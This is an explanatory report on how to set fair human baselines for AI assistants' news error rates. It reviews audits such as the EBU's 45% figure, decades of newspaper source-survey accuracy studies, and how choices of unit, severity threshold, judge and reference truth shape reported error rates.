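# Choosing fair human baselines when judging AI factual error rates

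## Why an AI error rate needs a human comparison

AI assistants are chatbots and search tools that answer questions in their own words, usually after searching the web. Many people now use them to follow the news, and since 2025 broadcasters, universities and fact-checking charities have been auditing the answers. An audit usually produces an error rate, which is the share of answers (or of smaller units, such as claims) that contain a fault. The best-known audit of AI news answers has no human baseline, which is the measured performance of people on the same task that researchers use to interpret an AI system's score.

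That audit comes from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public service broadcasters. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 media organizations judged 2,709 answers from four assistants and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 45% figure in July 2026, alongside a survey in which 10% of respondents used chatbots for news.

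The study had no human arm, so nobody knows how journalists would have scored on the same test. No reporter answered the same 30 questions at similar length and had the replies marked, unlabelled, by the same judges. If 5% of reporters' replies had contained a significant issue, the assistants' 45% would be damning. If 35% had, the assistants would be somewhat worse than professionals at a hard task. A rate of 35% is not absurd, since the judges marked answers down for thin context and poor sourcing as well as for wrong facts. EBU concedes that all media organizations make occasional errors of this type, but gives no rate for them.

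Without a human error rate, it is easy to compare AI assistants with perfection, a standard people rarely meet. *Studies of Human Error Rate*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites research that finds high rates of human error even on basic tasks and with double checking.

The gap also appears outside news. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 reports that introduce tests of question answering about images and found that 52 had no human baseline. Some fields have started to expect developers to account for a missing baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took the human version of a test and how its conditions differed from the AI's. Developers with no human baseline have to explain why and justify the reference point they use instead.

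### How an AI assistant answers a news question

A fair baseline needs people doing the same work as the AI. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically rewrites the user's question into one or more search queries, sends them to search providers, reviews the results, and may then send narrower queries. Its answer may include links to its sources. OpenAI warns that both the results and the citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect.

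An AI assistant can search the web, select pages and write an answer from them, or it can skip the first two steps and answer from its training. In September 2025, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues ran 4,706 queries on five AI search systems and ordinary Google search (*Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, 2025). A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o for which searching was optional consulted less than one web page per query on average, while Perplexity's Sonar consulted 14. On a query about the boxer Ricky Hatton's cause of death, the GPT-4o system wrongly answered that he was alive. When the possible answers were yes, no or neither, up to 27% of answers changed within five minutes, so an audit that collects only one answer per question would miss this variation.

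Most mistakes seem to happen before the chatbot starts writing. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories over two weeks in February 2026. They sorted the 1,497 errors by cause. In 39%, the system failed to find relevant material, and in another 33%, it found a page on the right subject but with different details and answered from that. Misreading a correct source accounted for about 3%.

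By contrast, a reporter covering an event interviews people, reads documents and watches things happen, often before anyone has published anything about it. Errors typically come from misheard names, mistaken sources and deadlines. An assistant interviews nobody, inherits any errors the press has already made, and may also retrieve the wrong page. Newspaper error rates, which researchers have collected since 1936, therefore measure errors in a different kind of work.

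Summarising a given text is a closer comparison, but it covers only the last step. The document has already been chosen, so the person or model summarising it cannot choose the wrong one, which is how over 70% of the errors Suzgun and colleagues found arose. The closest human equivalent to the whole task is probably a news desk researcher who has to answer a question without preparation, using the web, in a few minutes.

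### Four choices inside an error rate

Anyone measuring an error rate first has to choose the unit of counting (such as claims, answers or articles), the severity threshold (how serious a fault must be before it counts), who judges, and what the judge takes as the truth.

An invented example shows how much hangs on them. A user asks why the bridge in the town of Ostrey is closed, and an assistant replies:

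> Ostrey council closed the Mill Street bridge on 3 March after engineers found cracks in two of its supports. The bridge opened in 1931 and usually carries about 12,000 vehicles a day. Council leader Dana Whitlow called the closure "a painful but necessary step". Repairs will cost £4.2 million and take nine months. Buses now use the ring road, which adds about 20 minutes to the trip into town. Shopkeepers on Mill Street say trade has fallen by a third, and the council has promised them help with their business rates. An inspection in 2024 had already rated the bridge's condition "poor". Opposition councillors want an independent inquiry into why the council did not begin repairs then. The council's transport committee will discuss the closure on 19 March. Pedestrians and cyclists can still cross during the work.

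A checker could reasonably split this into 20 claims. Suppose 17 are beyond dispute and three are not. Whitlow's actual words were "a painful but unavoidable step", which the local paper, the Courier, quoted correctly. The traffic figure comes from a Courier story, while the council's own count is 9,500. The drop of a third is one shopkeeper's estimate, which the Courier loosely credited to "traders". In the table below, each row after the first changes a single choice.

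| Unit of counting | Severity threshold | Judge | Truth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Any fault | The reporter who interviewed the shopkeepers | Council records | 1 of 1 wrong (100%) |
| Claims | Any fault | The reporter who interviewed the shopkeepers | Council records | 3 of 20 wrong (15%) |
| Claims | Any fault | An outside checker | Council records | 2 of 20 wrong (10%) |
| Claims | Any fault | An outside checker | The Courier's story | 1 of 20 wrong (5%) |
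| Claims | Only faults that would materially mislead a reader | An outside checker | The Courier's story | 0 of 20 wrong (0%) |

Each of these scorings has some justification. But the Courier's own story also fails under the top row, because it has the same traffic figure and the same inflated claim about shopkeepers. An audit that scored only the assistant would report a 100% error rate without showing that the professional version did no better. The last two rows define the Courier's story as correct, so the Courier cannot be wrong under them. They may work for testing an assistant, but not for comparing it with the Courier.

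These choices change real figures about as much as invented ones. By the EBU study's counts, judges found significant problems with quotations in 128 answers, which is 12% of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation but under 5% of all 2,709 answers. The severity threshold makes a larger difference in percentage points, since the study's 45% for significant issues rises to 81% when minor issues count too.

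The effect of the judge is harder to isolate. According to DW (2025), the German international broadcaster, the EBU's judges relied on their own expertise and professional sourcing and did not know which assistant had written an answer. They did know that they were reading AI output. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports that DW's journalists found notable flaws in 53% of answers, while the BBC's journalists found significant issues in 37%. Some of that gap may come from stricter judging, from differences in the questions, or from the prompts, which told the assistants to prefer DW's sources in one case and the BBC's in the other. The published percentages do not separate these effects.

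Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes an example from the study by Suzgun and colleagues. A chatbot was asked what share of the world's merchant mariners are Indian. The BBC Hindi article behind the question gave 7%, but the chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%, answered 10%, and was marked wrong. Suzgun and colleagues accept that such answers would be defensible as general knowledge. A journalist who had consulted the same site would have been marked wrong too.

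An audit can also check whether the pages an answer links to support it, which gives a different result. Oumi, an AI startup, checked whether the AI Overviews that Google places above its search results were correct, and whether the cited pages supported each sentence. About nine in ten were correct. But The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that in the newer of two rounds, the links did not fully support 56% of the correct answers. Only about four in ten answers were therefore both correct and fully supported. Anyone quoting a human figure beside these numbers has to say whether the humans were judged on correctness, support, or both.

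### Three questions a baseline can answer

People who ask how an assistant compares with humans may want to know whether it is as good as a professional, whether a reader is better off using it, or whether it is good enough to deploy. These questions can easily have different answers. Suppose that on a set of news questions, journalists make significant errors in 10% of their answers, an assistant in 20%, and ordinary readers with a search engine and five minutes in 35%. The assistant is worse than a professional, but most readers gain by using it. Whether anyone should deploy it is still an open question.

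Testing whether an AI assistant matches a professional journalist requires journalists to do the same task under the same conditions. Similar experiments exist outside news. *AI "Errors"* (Menkveld, 2026) describes giving AI systems the same instructions that 164 human research teams had earlier followed to estimate six annual trends from one sample of data. With that many teams, the baseline is a spread of human results, so readers can see whether an AI's answer falls outside the range of ordinary human disagreement. Menkveld calls the differences "AI errors" and grants that treating the humans as the gold standard is open to debate. Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance* describes a smaller trial, in which ten staff of ASIC, Australia's corporate regulator, did the same summarising task as an AI model. The reviewers did not know that AI was involved,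 and they strongly preferred the human summaries. The model is long out of date, but the trial's design is still sound.

Testing people and AI under the same conditions takes care, because the details of a test can change the result. In the image study by Kang and colleagues, 13 of 20 AI models beat people who saw each picture for 80 milliseconds, but only 6 of the same 20 beat people who read the question in advance and looked for as long as they liked. The format also affects AI scores. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the multiple-choice options from one day's news questions, the chatbots' accuracy fell from 87% to about 70%. The lower figure is the one to compare with a journalist who answers without options.

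Whether an AI assistant leaves readers better off depends on what they would otherwise use, which is rarely a journalist. The comparator, meaning the people or existing service that the AI is compared with, might be a search engine, a social media feed, or nothing at all. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports on a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. The testers wrote queries around false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. This comparison is more useful than the 45% figure to someone choosing between a chatbot and a search engine, but it covers propaganda rather than ordinary news and involves no human test-takers. To learn how often readers end up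 believing something false, a study would have to give some readers the assistant and others the search engine, then check what they believed afterward.

Deciding whether to deploy an AI assistant requires judging what error rate is acceptable as well as measuring it. The EBU asks in its study's conclusion what level of performance is "good enough" if assistants keep improving. A baseline can show that an assistant errs no more often than the people whose work it would replace or supplement, but it cannot settle whether that is the right bar, because a single false answer about a medicine or a war may do more damage than a dozen wrong dates, and because newsrooms have procedures for correcting themselves. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report of its chatbot benchmark, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact commits to holding machines to the same high standards as people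 in public life. Anyone who wants to apply that standard needs to know how people do on the same questions.

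## What newspaper accuracy studies found and how far to trust them

The longest record of how often journalists make mistakes comes from newspapers. Since 1936, researchers have sent published stories to the people cited in them and asked those people to mark the errors. These source surveys usually find at least one error in 40% to 60% of stories. That range can't simply serve as the human baseline for an AI assistant's error rate, because the people marking errors have a stake in the story and the surveys count almost any fault, down to a misspelling.

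### Source surveys from 1936 to 1980

Mitchell Charnley, a former journalist at the University of Minnesota, ran the first source survey. According to *Accuracy in Journalism* (Porlezza, 2019), he wanted evidence on the common complaint that newspapers are always wrong. He cut 1,000 stories from three Minneapolis dailies and mailed each to a person named in it, asking about inaccuracies. People returned 591 stories and found errors in 46% of those. They complained most often about "meaning", then about wrong names and titles. They also said many of the mistakes had already appeared in earlier articles.

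Later researchers kept the method, largely because it is simple. The person in a story already knows how to spell their own name and what they told the reporter, which an outsider might need hours to find out. In 1965 Charles Brown used the method on 42 weekly papers in Oklahoma and got an error rate of 41%, the lowest in the series of studies. Porlezza suggests that weeklies do better because they have more time.

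Fred Berry surveyed three dailies in the San Francisco Bay Area in 1967 and distinguished factual errors from subjective ones. Factual errors are checkable mistakes, such as a wrong date or address. Subjective errors are technically correct but misleading to a source, such as an omission or an exaggeration. William Blankenburg applied the distinction to a rural daily in Oregon and a suburban one in California. Sources found errors in 60% of stories and complained most about omissions, misquotations, headlines and emphasis.

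Complaints about emphasis can be impossible to settle because no document can show whether the reporter or the source is right. Gary Lawrence and David Grey went back to Blankenburg's sample and interviewed both reporters and sources. *Source Control and Evaluation of Newspaper Inaccuracies* (Tillinghast, 1982) describes one case in which a reporter had mentioned a new school official's race near the top of the story. The source called this an error of overemphasis because it seemed to make race matter more than the official's qualifications.

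Scott Maier of the University of Oregon later gathered the main results into a table, which the journalist Jonathan Stray reproduces:

| Researcher and year | Stories with an error | Errors per story | Stories returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charnley, 1936 | 46% | 0.77 | 591 |
| Brown, 1965 | 41% | 0.86 | 143 |
| Berry, 1967 | 54% | 1.52 | 270 |
| Blankenburg, 1968 | 60% | 1.17 | 332 |
| Marshall, 1974 | 52% | 1.12 | 267 |
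| Tillinghast, 1980 | 47% | 0.91 | 270 |
| Maier, 1999 | 55% | 1.13 | 286 |
| Maier and Meyer, 2005 | 61% | 1.36 | 3,287 |

Which newspapers look more accurate depends on the unit, because Berry found more errors per story than Blankenburg did but found errors in a smaller share of stories.

### Maier's study of 14 American newspapers

Maier ran the last and largest survey in the table with Philip Meyer of the University of North Carolina. Farhi (2012), in *Mistaken Nation*, dates the fieldwork to 2002 and 2003. The procedure was more careful than Charnley's, as described in Newswatch's *Almost 98 per cent of errors in US newspapers go uncorrected* (2007). For each newspaper, researchers clipped every bylined, locally produced story from the front, metro, business and lifestyle sections until they had 400. They left out sport, columns, reviews and editorials. From each story they took the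 first person mentioned who had first-hand knowledge of the event, and found that person's address. They mailed no surveys until they had all 400 stories, because reporters who heard about the survey might have taken more care.

Sources received a four-page questionnaire with a fixed list of factual and subjective errors. They were asked to rate the severity of each error they found from 1 (minor) to 7 (major).

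The newspapers were not a random sample of the American press. Meyer wanted to relate accuracy to credibility and profits, so the team worked in cities where the Knight Foundation, which paid for the study, already had survey data on trust in the local paper. Carolina Data Desk's *Status Report* (2004) describes a plan to cover as many of 33 newspapers as time and money would allow; the team covered 22.

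Maier's *Accuracy Matters* (2005) covers 14 newspapers. The researchers sent 4,800 stories to their sources and got 3,287 back, a response rate of 68%. Sources found a factual error in 48% of the returned stories, a subjective error in 46.5%, and an error of either kind in 61%, so about a third of the stories had both. The share of stories in which sources found a factual error ranged from 42% at the best newspaper to 57% at the worst.

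*News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) breaks the American results down by type of error and compares them with results from its own Swiss survey. Severity is the average rating on the scale of 1 to 7.

| Type of error | US stories | US severity | Swiss stories | Swiss severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Factual* | | | | |
| Misquotation | 21.0% | 3.0 | 26.5% | 2.5 |
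| Wrong headline | 14.7% | 3.1 | 26.6% | 2.4 |
| Wrong numbers | 12.9% | 2.8 | 12.4% | 2.6 |
| Misspelling | 10.0% | 1.9 | 12.9% | 1.7 |
| Wrong job title | 8.5% | 2.6 | 11.6% | 2.7 |
| Wrong name | 3.4% | 3.1 | 8.0% | 3.6 |
| Wrong location | 2.7% | 2.9 | 3.1% | 3.3 |
| Wrong time | 2.2% | 2.6 | 4.3% | 2.7 |
| Wrong date | 2.2% | 3.1 | 3.1% | 3.0 |
| Wrong address | 1.7% | 3.3 | 2.7% | 3.1 |
| Wrong age | 1.4% | 2.6 | 2.6% | 2.2 |
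| *Subjective* | | | | |
| Essential information missing | 27.9% | 3.0 | 34.5% | 2.7 |
| Distorted quotes | 21.3% | 2.9 | 28.0% | 2.6 |
| Sensationalized story | 18.3% | 3.2 | 21.0% | 2.7 |
| Misleading numbers | 12.7% | 3.1 | 14.3% | 2.7 |
| Understated story | 10.6% | 2.9 | 4.7% | 2.0 |

American sources gave factual errors and subjective errors the same average severity, 2.8, which is well towards the minor end of the scale. Slate, reporting on Maier's later work with ten of the papers, describes most of the errors as relatively minor, such as a wrong title or age. But the average could be 2.8 because nearly every error was rated 3, or because most were rated 1 and a substantial minority were rated 7. The second pattern would be much more worrying, and the averages cannot rule it out.

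The 48% figure is also uncertain because researchers disagree about which errors are factual. The two most common factual errors in the table are misquotations and wrong headlines. Berry had counted headlines as subjective. Tillinghast read the individual complaints about misquotation in a later survey and classified them as subjective too, because most were matters of judgment. Blankenburg thought neither kind of error fit well in either category. If both are excluded, the share of Maier's stories with a factual error falls from 48% to somewhere between 13% and 45%, depending on how often several errors occurred in the same story.

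Meyer's book about the project, *The Vanishing Newspaper* (2004), gives slightly different figures from Maier's paper. The American Journalism Review reports Meyer's overall rate as 59%, compared with 61% in Maier's paper. The gap may come from the number of newspapers, since Maier's article in Nieman Reports, a Harvard journalism magazine, gives "over 59 percent" as the rate for all 22 newspapers. Porlezza and colleagues explain that Meyer and Maier also sorted the same data into factual and subjective errors differently, with Maier staying as close as possible to the categories of Charnley and later researchers. Sorting alone should not change the share of stories with an error of any kind.

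Later accounts have confused the numbers further. The European Journalism Observatory's *More errors in US newspapers* (2006) describes the 61% as the share of stories with factual inaccuracies, but that share was 48%. Farhi, in an article about journalists' mistakes, writes that the researchers questioned 4,800 sources about 400 stories. Anyone comparing newspaper and AI figures should start from the 48% or the 61% and say which one they are using.

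### The Swiss and Italian surveys

Porlezza and colleagues applied the American method in Switzerland and Italy between May and December 2008. They chose five regional dailies in each country, collected 200 signed stories from each paper, and sent every story to its main source, by email where they could. Swiss sources returned 504 of 1,000 stories and found factual errors in 60% of those returned. Italian sources returned only 154 of 1,000 and found factual errors in 52%.

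The researchers had expected Italy to do worst, since they considered its journalism less professionalized. Instead the Swiss papers, with their highly educated staff, had the highest error rate of the three countries. The researchers warn against concluding that Swiss regional papers are sloppier than American ones, or ranking the countries at all, because they had only five newspapers from each European country and too few Italian replies to conclude much. After only 5% of sources replied about a Sicilian paper, they also replaced a second southern paper in the Italian sample with a northern one.

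The study offers two explanations for the high Swiss rate. Swiss papers may let more errors through, because European reporters tended to check each other's work, while American stories traditionally passed at least two full-time editors before publication. Or Swiss sources may be stricter. They gave their errors a lower average severity than American sources did (2.5 against 2.8) and rated their newspapers as more credible, which would fit sources who report minor errors that Americans let pass. The largest single difference was in headlines, which Swiss sources objected to almost twice as often, and strict and relaxed readers would be especially likely to disagree about those.

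If the strictness of sources can differ this much between Switzerland and the United States, it can differ between any two groups of judges. The same doubt applies to comparisons between newspapers and AI assistants, where the judges have had even less in common.

### How good are sources as judges?

In *Getting the Facts Straight in a Digital Era*, Porlezza and Russ-Mohl (2012) argue that a researcher with thousands of local stories to check has a practical reason to rely on sources, because nobody is better placed to spot errors than the people in the stories. That seems right for names, job titles and what somebody said at a meeting, but less obviously so for whether a story was sensational.

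William Tillinghast tested whether reporters agreed with their sources about errors (*Newspaper Errors*, Tillinghast 1982). In the summer of 1980, he sent 496 stories from two San Jose dailies to their main sources, then showed the complaints to the 47 reporters who had written the stories. Sources reported errors in 47% of the 270 stories that came back. Excluding headlines, which reporters do not usually write, the sources made 200 claims of error. Reporters disputed 78% of these claims, including 54% of the alleged factual errors and 95% of the alleged subjective ones.

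If reporters accepted 22% of 200 claims, they admitted to about 44 errors, so at most about one story in six contained an error that its own reporter acknowledged. The true rate, if there is one, probably lies between this rough figure and the sources' 47%.

Tillinghast's companion paper quotes some of the disputes. Reporters conceded errors on facts the source clearly had authority over, such as when a paper had called a vice president an executive director or reported a $2.5 million loss as $250,000, but they defended their paraphrases. A shopkeeper complained that the business was "a store not a shop". When a college newspaper adviser who had talked about beer and wine advertisements objected to the word "liquor", the reporter replied that it was all alcohol. A city councilman objected that some reservoirs would be ready in the fall, not in the summer as the paper had reported, but the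 public works director had told the reporter "late September".

In other complaints, sources were defending their own interests. A judge who had lifted a city's ban on fireworks conceded that the article was accurate and the quotes correct, but objected that it made the judge look insensitive to the risk of fire. A church leader was angry that the paper had believed former members. Sources are also reluctant to take blame. In Maier's survey, they attributed errors to the reporter's poor understanding of the subject in 26% of flawed stories, and to wrong information from a source in fewer than 1%.

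Reporters have interests too, so their denials do not settle whether a story contained an error. In San Jose, reporters aged 35 or younger accepted 14% of the claims against them, while older reporters accepted 40%. Tillinghast argues that if the sources were mistaken, both groups should have disputed their claims at about the same rate. The gap suggests that some of the younger reporters were denying real errors. However, reporters who had worked for three or more newspapers accepted fewer claims than those who had worked for one or two, so more experienced reporters were not always more candid.

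Subjective errors are also worth counting even though reporters reject them, because a story can get every name and number right and still mislead badly. In Maier's data, stories with more severe errors were rated less credible, and the correlation was stronger for subjective errors (−0.62) than for factual errors (−0.46). In an earlier study, described by the American radio programme On the Media, Maier surveyed people who appeared in the News & Observer's stories. Those who complained of bias mostly blamed reporters for not taking the time to put things in context, and seldom suspected a political agenda.

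The problems so far would push the error rate up, but others push it down. Blankenburg found that sources are less critical of a reporter they know personally, which helps a small-town paper whose reporter meets the same officials every week. Porlezza cites interviews in which people in the news often cared more about having appeared in the paper, and about the circumstances, than about strict accuracy. Sources can also judge only the parts of a story they know about.

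The most serious gap in source surveys is that they cannot detect the source's own mistakes. Farhi, a Washington Post reporter, gives an example from personal experience. In 2012, the economist Clyde Prestowitz told Farhi that early editions of a book by the broadcaster Fareed Zakaria had used a quotation from one of Prestowitz's books without credit. Farhi wrote the story, but Zakaria had credited Prestowitz in every edition, and the Post retracted the article and apologized to Zakaria. If a researcher had mailed Prestowitz the article with a questionnaire, he might well have marked no errors. Such a survey measures whether a story agrees with the source's version of events, which is often but not always true.

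Better reporting can look less accurate. In San Jose, sources found errors in 42% of stories that relied on a single source and 52% of stories that drew on several. Tillinghast argues that a sole source controls what goes into the story. A reporter who calls a second person may print something the first wanted left out, and the first may then complain.

### Missing replies and missing stories

Many people never send the questionnaire back, and nobody knows how accurate the stories they were asked about were. The next table shows how much this could change the results. The "lowest" column gives the error rate if none of those stories contained an error, and the "highest" column gives the rate if all of them did.

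| Survey | Errors counted | Sent | Returned | Rate found | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charnley, Minneapolis | Any | 1,000 | 591 | 46% | 27% | 68% |
| Tillinghast, San Jose | Any | 496 | 270 | 47% | 26% | 71% |
| Maier, 14 US papers | Factual | 4,800 | 3,287 | 48% | 33% | 65% |
| Porlezza and colleagues, Switzerland | Factual | 1,000 | 504 | 60% | 30% | 80% |
| Porlezza and colleagues, Italy | Factual | 1,000 | 154 | 52% | 8% | 93% |

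Both extremes are very unlikely, but even the direction of the bias is hard to determine. People with a grievance may be keener to fill in a form about errors, which would inflate the rate. They may also have given up on the newspaper and not replied, which would lower it. Porlezza and colleagues speculate that some Italians did not reply because they expected the study to change nothing. The Italian result does not hold up under this uncertainty, but Maier's does fairly well, because even on the most generous assumption, a third of the stories sent out contained something that a source would call a factual error.

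The surveys also leave out much of what a newspaper prints. Maier's team took only local stories with bylines, and the European team excluded agency copy. A German study by Barbara Baerns, which Porlezza and colleagues summarize, found that around 90% of the news agencies supplied was correct, though newspapers passed on the rest uncorrected. Baerns did not use a source survey, so her rate isn't directly comparable with theirs. Still, someone who reads a whole newspaper, including agency reports, may well meet errors less often than 48% or 61% of the time.

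Longer stories are more likely to contain errors. In San Jose, sources found errors in 40% of stories under ten column inches and in 63% of those over twenty. The share of stories with errors therefore depends partly on how long the stories are. It also doesn't distinguish a story with one error from a story with five. In Maier's follow-up study of ten papers, 1,220 flawed stories contained 2,615 factual errors.

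### Checking stories against records

In 1979, Douglas Kocher and Eugene Shaw proposed record comparison, a way to measure newspaper accuracy without relying on sources' opinions. The researcher chooses an official record before looking at the coverage, treats it as correct, and counts the places where newspapers depart from it. A second researcher using the same record should get nearly the same count.

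Most of what newspapers print can't be checked against an official record. In the invented story about the bridge at Ostrey, council records would show that the traffic figure is wrong, but no archive holds the takings of the shops on Mill Street. A record comparison therefore tests the parts of a story that are easiest to check, which are likely to be the parts a careful reporter gets right. It can't detect omissions or slant unless the researcher also decides what the story should have included.

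The record that a study checks news stories against may itself be wrong. Porlezza and Russ-Mohl point to the American government's claim before the invasion of Iraq that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. A study that used official statements as its standard in 2003 would have marked down the reporters who doubted that claim.

Where good records exist, researchers can check news coverage against them on a larger scale than any mail survey can reach. An essay series on MediaWell, a site of the Social Science Research Council, describes projects that link newspaper coverage to databases of events and compare American television networks' reporting on unemployment with the economic data. These projects look for systematic distortion across many stories, so they would not detect a wrong name in a single story.

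A 2009 Irish study is useful because it used both sources and outside checkers to find errors. Carl Fox and colleagues surveyed people cited in 14 Irish newspapers, and 134 replied. Porlezza and colleagues report that only 3.4% of them, or four or five people, rated the errors they found as serious or very serious. Fox's team also fact-checked 54 newspaper items and found only 25 free of error. A newspaper publisher could accurately quote the first result and a critic the second, because the survey figure counts sources who thought they had found a serious error, while the fact-check counted errors of any severity.

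The fact-check also provides modest evidence that sources are not inventing most of their complaints. Outside checkers found errors in 54% of items, which is in the middle of the range that source surveys produce. The evidence is limited because the checkers covered only 54 items, so chance alone could have put the result anywhere from about 40% to 67%. They may also have found different errors from those a source would have noticed.

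### Other media and specialist news

Nearly all the figures above describe local stories in printed newspapers. Smaller studies have used similar methods on other kinds of news. For NewsLab's *They identified someone else with my name on the screen*, Gary Hanson and Stan Wearden of Kent State University sent people tapes of television stories they had appeared in, and 85 replied. Their list of factual errors includes "incomplete interview", at 41%, which a newspaper researcher would probably have called an omission and counted as subjective, so the television results are hard to compare with Maier's.

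Science news seems to contain more errors than general news. Tillinghast's review of earlier work gives 2.16 to 6.2 errors per story for science and other specialist subjects, against 0.75 to 1.5 for general news, and only 9% to 31% of the specialist stories were free of error. But in Tillinghast's own San Jose survey, sources found errors in 32% of specialist stories, which were mostly about education and transport, and in nearly 63% of general ones. Scientists may be unusually exacting judges, or science may be harder to report than subjects such as transport. Either way, a baseline for AI answers about science should come from science reporting.

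These studies provide more evidence about how online news is edited than about how many errors it contains. Maier describes John Russial's survey of 155 American newspapers, in which only half the newsrooms always copyedited their online stories. Among papers with a circulation above 100,000, a quarter said they never did. This is a reason to expect more mistakes online, but Russial did not measure error rates.

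### Have error rates risen?

Several accounts of this research say that newspapers have become less accurate. Porlezza and Russ-Mohl write that American error rates "have been rising" over more than 70 years. The European Journalism Observatory compares Charnley's 46% with Maier's 61% and concludes that American journalists have become more prone to error. Stray looks at the same table but thinks the rate has held about steady.

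The comparison between Charnley's 46% and Maier's 61% is weak. Berry did not formally separate factual from subjective errors until 1967, and later questionnaires gave sources a list of subjective faults that Charnley's sources did not have in that form. Sources make more complaints when they are given a longer list. Stray sets aside Maier's subjective errors, which leaves 48%, almost the same as Charnley's figure. This comparison is fairer but still imperfect, because the most common complaint in 1936 was about "meaning", which sounds more subjective than factual.

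The studies in between do not form a trend. Blankenburg's sources found errors in 60% of stories in 1968, practically Maier's figure, and the rate in San Jose twelve years later was back at 47%. Errors per story were highest in Berry's 1967 study. A straight line through the eight rates in Maier's table rises by a little under two percentage points a decade, but points this scattered would give a slope at least as steep by chance about one time in seven. Each study also looked at different newspapers, from Oklahoma weeklies to big-city dailies, so some of the movement must come from the choice of papers. The evidence does not show that error rates rose between 1936 and 2003, but it is also too weak to show that they stayed level.

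There are better grounds for suspecting that error rates rose after 2003. According to AJR's review, Meyer found that each additional staff member per 1,000 copies of home-county circulation was associated with an error rate 4.4 points lower, and American newsrooms have since lost many of their staff. Maier told Farhi in 2012 that reporters and editors were doing more work with less scrutiny, and that it was no surprise errors were creeping into copy. But Meyer and Maier had not repeated their survey by then, and the table of main accuracy studies in Porlezza's 2019 review ends with the Swiss and Italian stories of 2008.

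## What studies of AI news answers measured

Most newspaper researchers since 1936 have copied Charnley's method. People who audit AI news answers have mostly invented their own methods, and their headline error rates range from 4% to over 60%. The EBU study, for example, had journalists judge whole answers. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes how the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, asked AI search tools to trace excerpts back to articles. Suzgun and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, tested AI on single facts from the day's news, and Full Fact asked chatbots the same few questions every day.

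| | EBU | Columbia Journalism Review | Suzgun and colleagues | Full Fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer questions that audiences had searched for | Name the article an excerpt came from | Answer multiple-choice questions on same-day BBC stories | Answer the same civic questions every day |
| Systems | Free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, May and June 2025 | Eight AI search tools, early 2025 | Six chatbots from four companies, February 2026 | Several leading chatbots, over ten weeks in 2026 |
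| Unit | 2,709 answers | 1,600 queries | 12,600 answers to 2,100 questions | Repeated answers to 22 questions |
| Counted as wrong | A significant issue on any of five criteria | Failure to identify the article | Any option except the one the BBC story supports | Faults on five criteria |
| Judges | 271 journalists at 22 broadcasters | Tow Center researchers | Software | Full Fact's own team |
| Result | 45% of answers | Over 60% of queries | 4% to 31% of answers, depending on the chatbot | Many reliable answers, some outdated or oversimplified |

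The systems differ in age, but they were also given very different tasks, and the auditors defined a wrong answer in very different ways.

### Whole answers, judged by journalists

The EBU and the BBC took their 30 core questions from real audience searches. They favoured topics that most of the broadcasters had covered, and they did not consider how hard a question was or try to trick the assistants. The questions range from "How many countries will the 2026 FIFA World Cup be played in?" to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?"

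Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put these questions to the four assistants in 14 languages. Finland's Yle did so twice, in Finnish and Swedish, for a total of 23 sets and 2,760 possible answers. The organizers dropped refusals, failed attempts and answers that nobody was available to judge, leaving 2,709. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks for the test. They also began each question with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible".

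The journalists rated every answer on accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, context, and editorialization, meaning opinions the assistant added that a reader might attribute to the broadcaster. They rated each criterion as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. An answer was included in the 45% if it had a significant issue on any of the five criteria.

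Sourcing was the most common failure, with significant issues in 31% of answers, followed by accuracy at 20%, context at 14%, and the other two criteria at 6% each. The accuracy figure is the closest of these to a factual error rate, but the complaints behind it ranged from plain errors to fine distinctions in wording. Weeks after Pope Francis died, three of the four assistants told at least one broadcaster that he was still pope, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death. Spain's RTVE objected to ChatGPT saying that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience" when the source suggested a lack of "preparation". A newspaper researcher would probably have called that a subjective error.

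Results depended heavily on the questions chosen. Excluding sourcing problems, judges found a significant issue in 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" and in 9% of answers about the World Cup. Thirty questions like the World Cup one would have made the same assistants look several times better. Nobody has established what a representative mix of news questions would be, which is one reason a human baseline has to use the same questions the AI answered.

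### How one assistant moved the average

Gemini had a significant issue in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall rate falls from 45% to about 34%.

Nearly all of that gap comes from sourcing. Judges found significant sourcing issues in 72% of Gemini's answers, compared with 24% of ChatGPT's and 15% for each of the other two. Gemini gave a quarter of the answers in the study but accounted for more than half of the significant sourcing issues.

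Two problems explain most of Gemini's poor results on sourcing. In 42% of its answers, Gemini gave no link to a specific page, which the EBU automatically counted as a significant issue. In 54%, it credited a source incorrectly or in a way that nobody could check, while no other assistant did so in more than 4% of answers. One answer to NPR described its points as "drawn from NPR sources" but listed 11 sources, none of them NPR's. The EBU suspects that Gemini was responding to the test's request for the broadcaster's own material. If so, the test itself caused some of these errors, because few ordinary users begin their questions with such a request. The request is less likely to explain the missing links.

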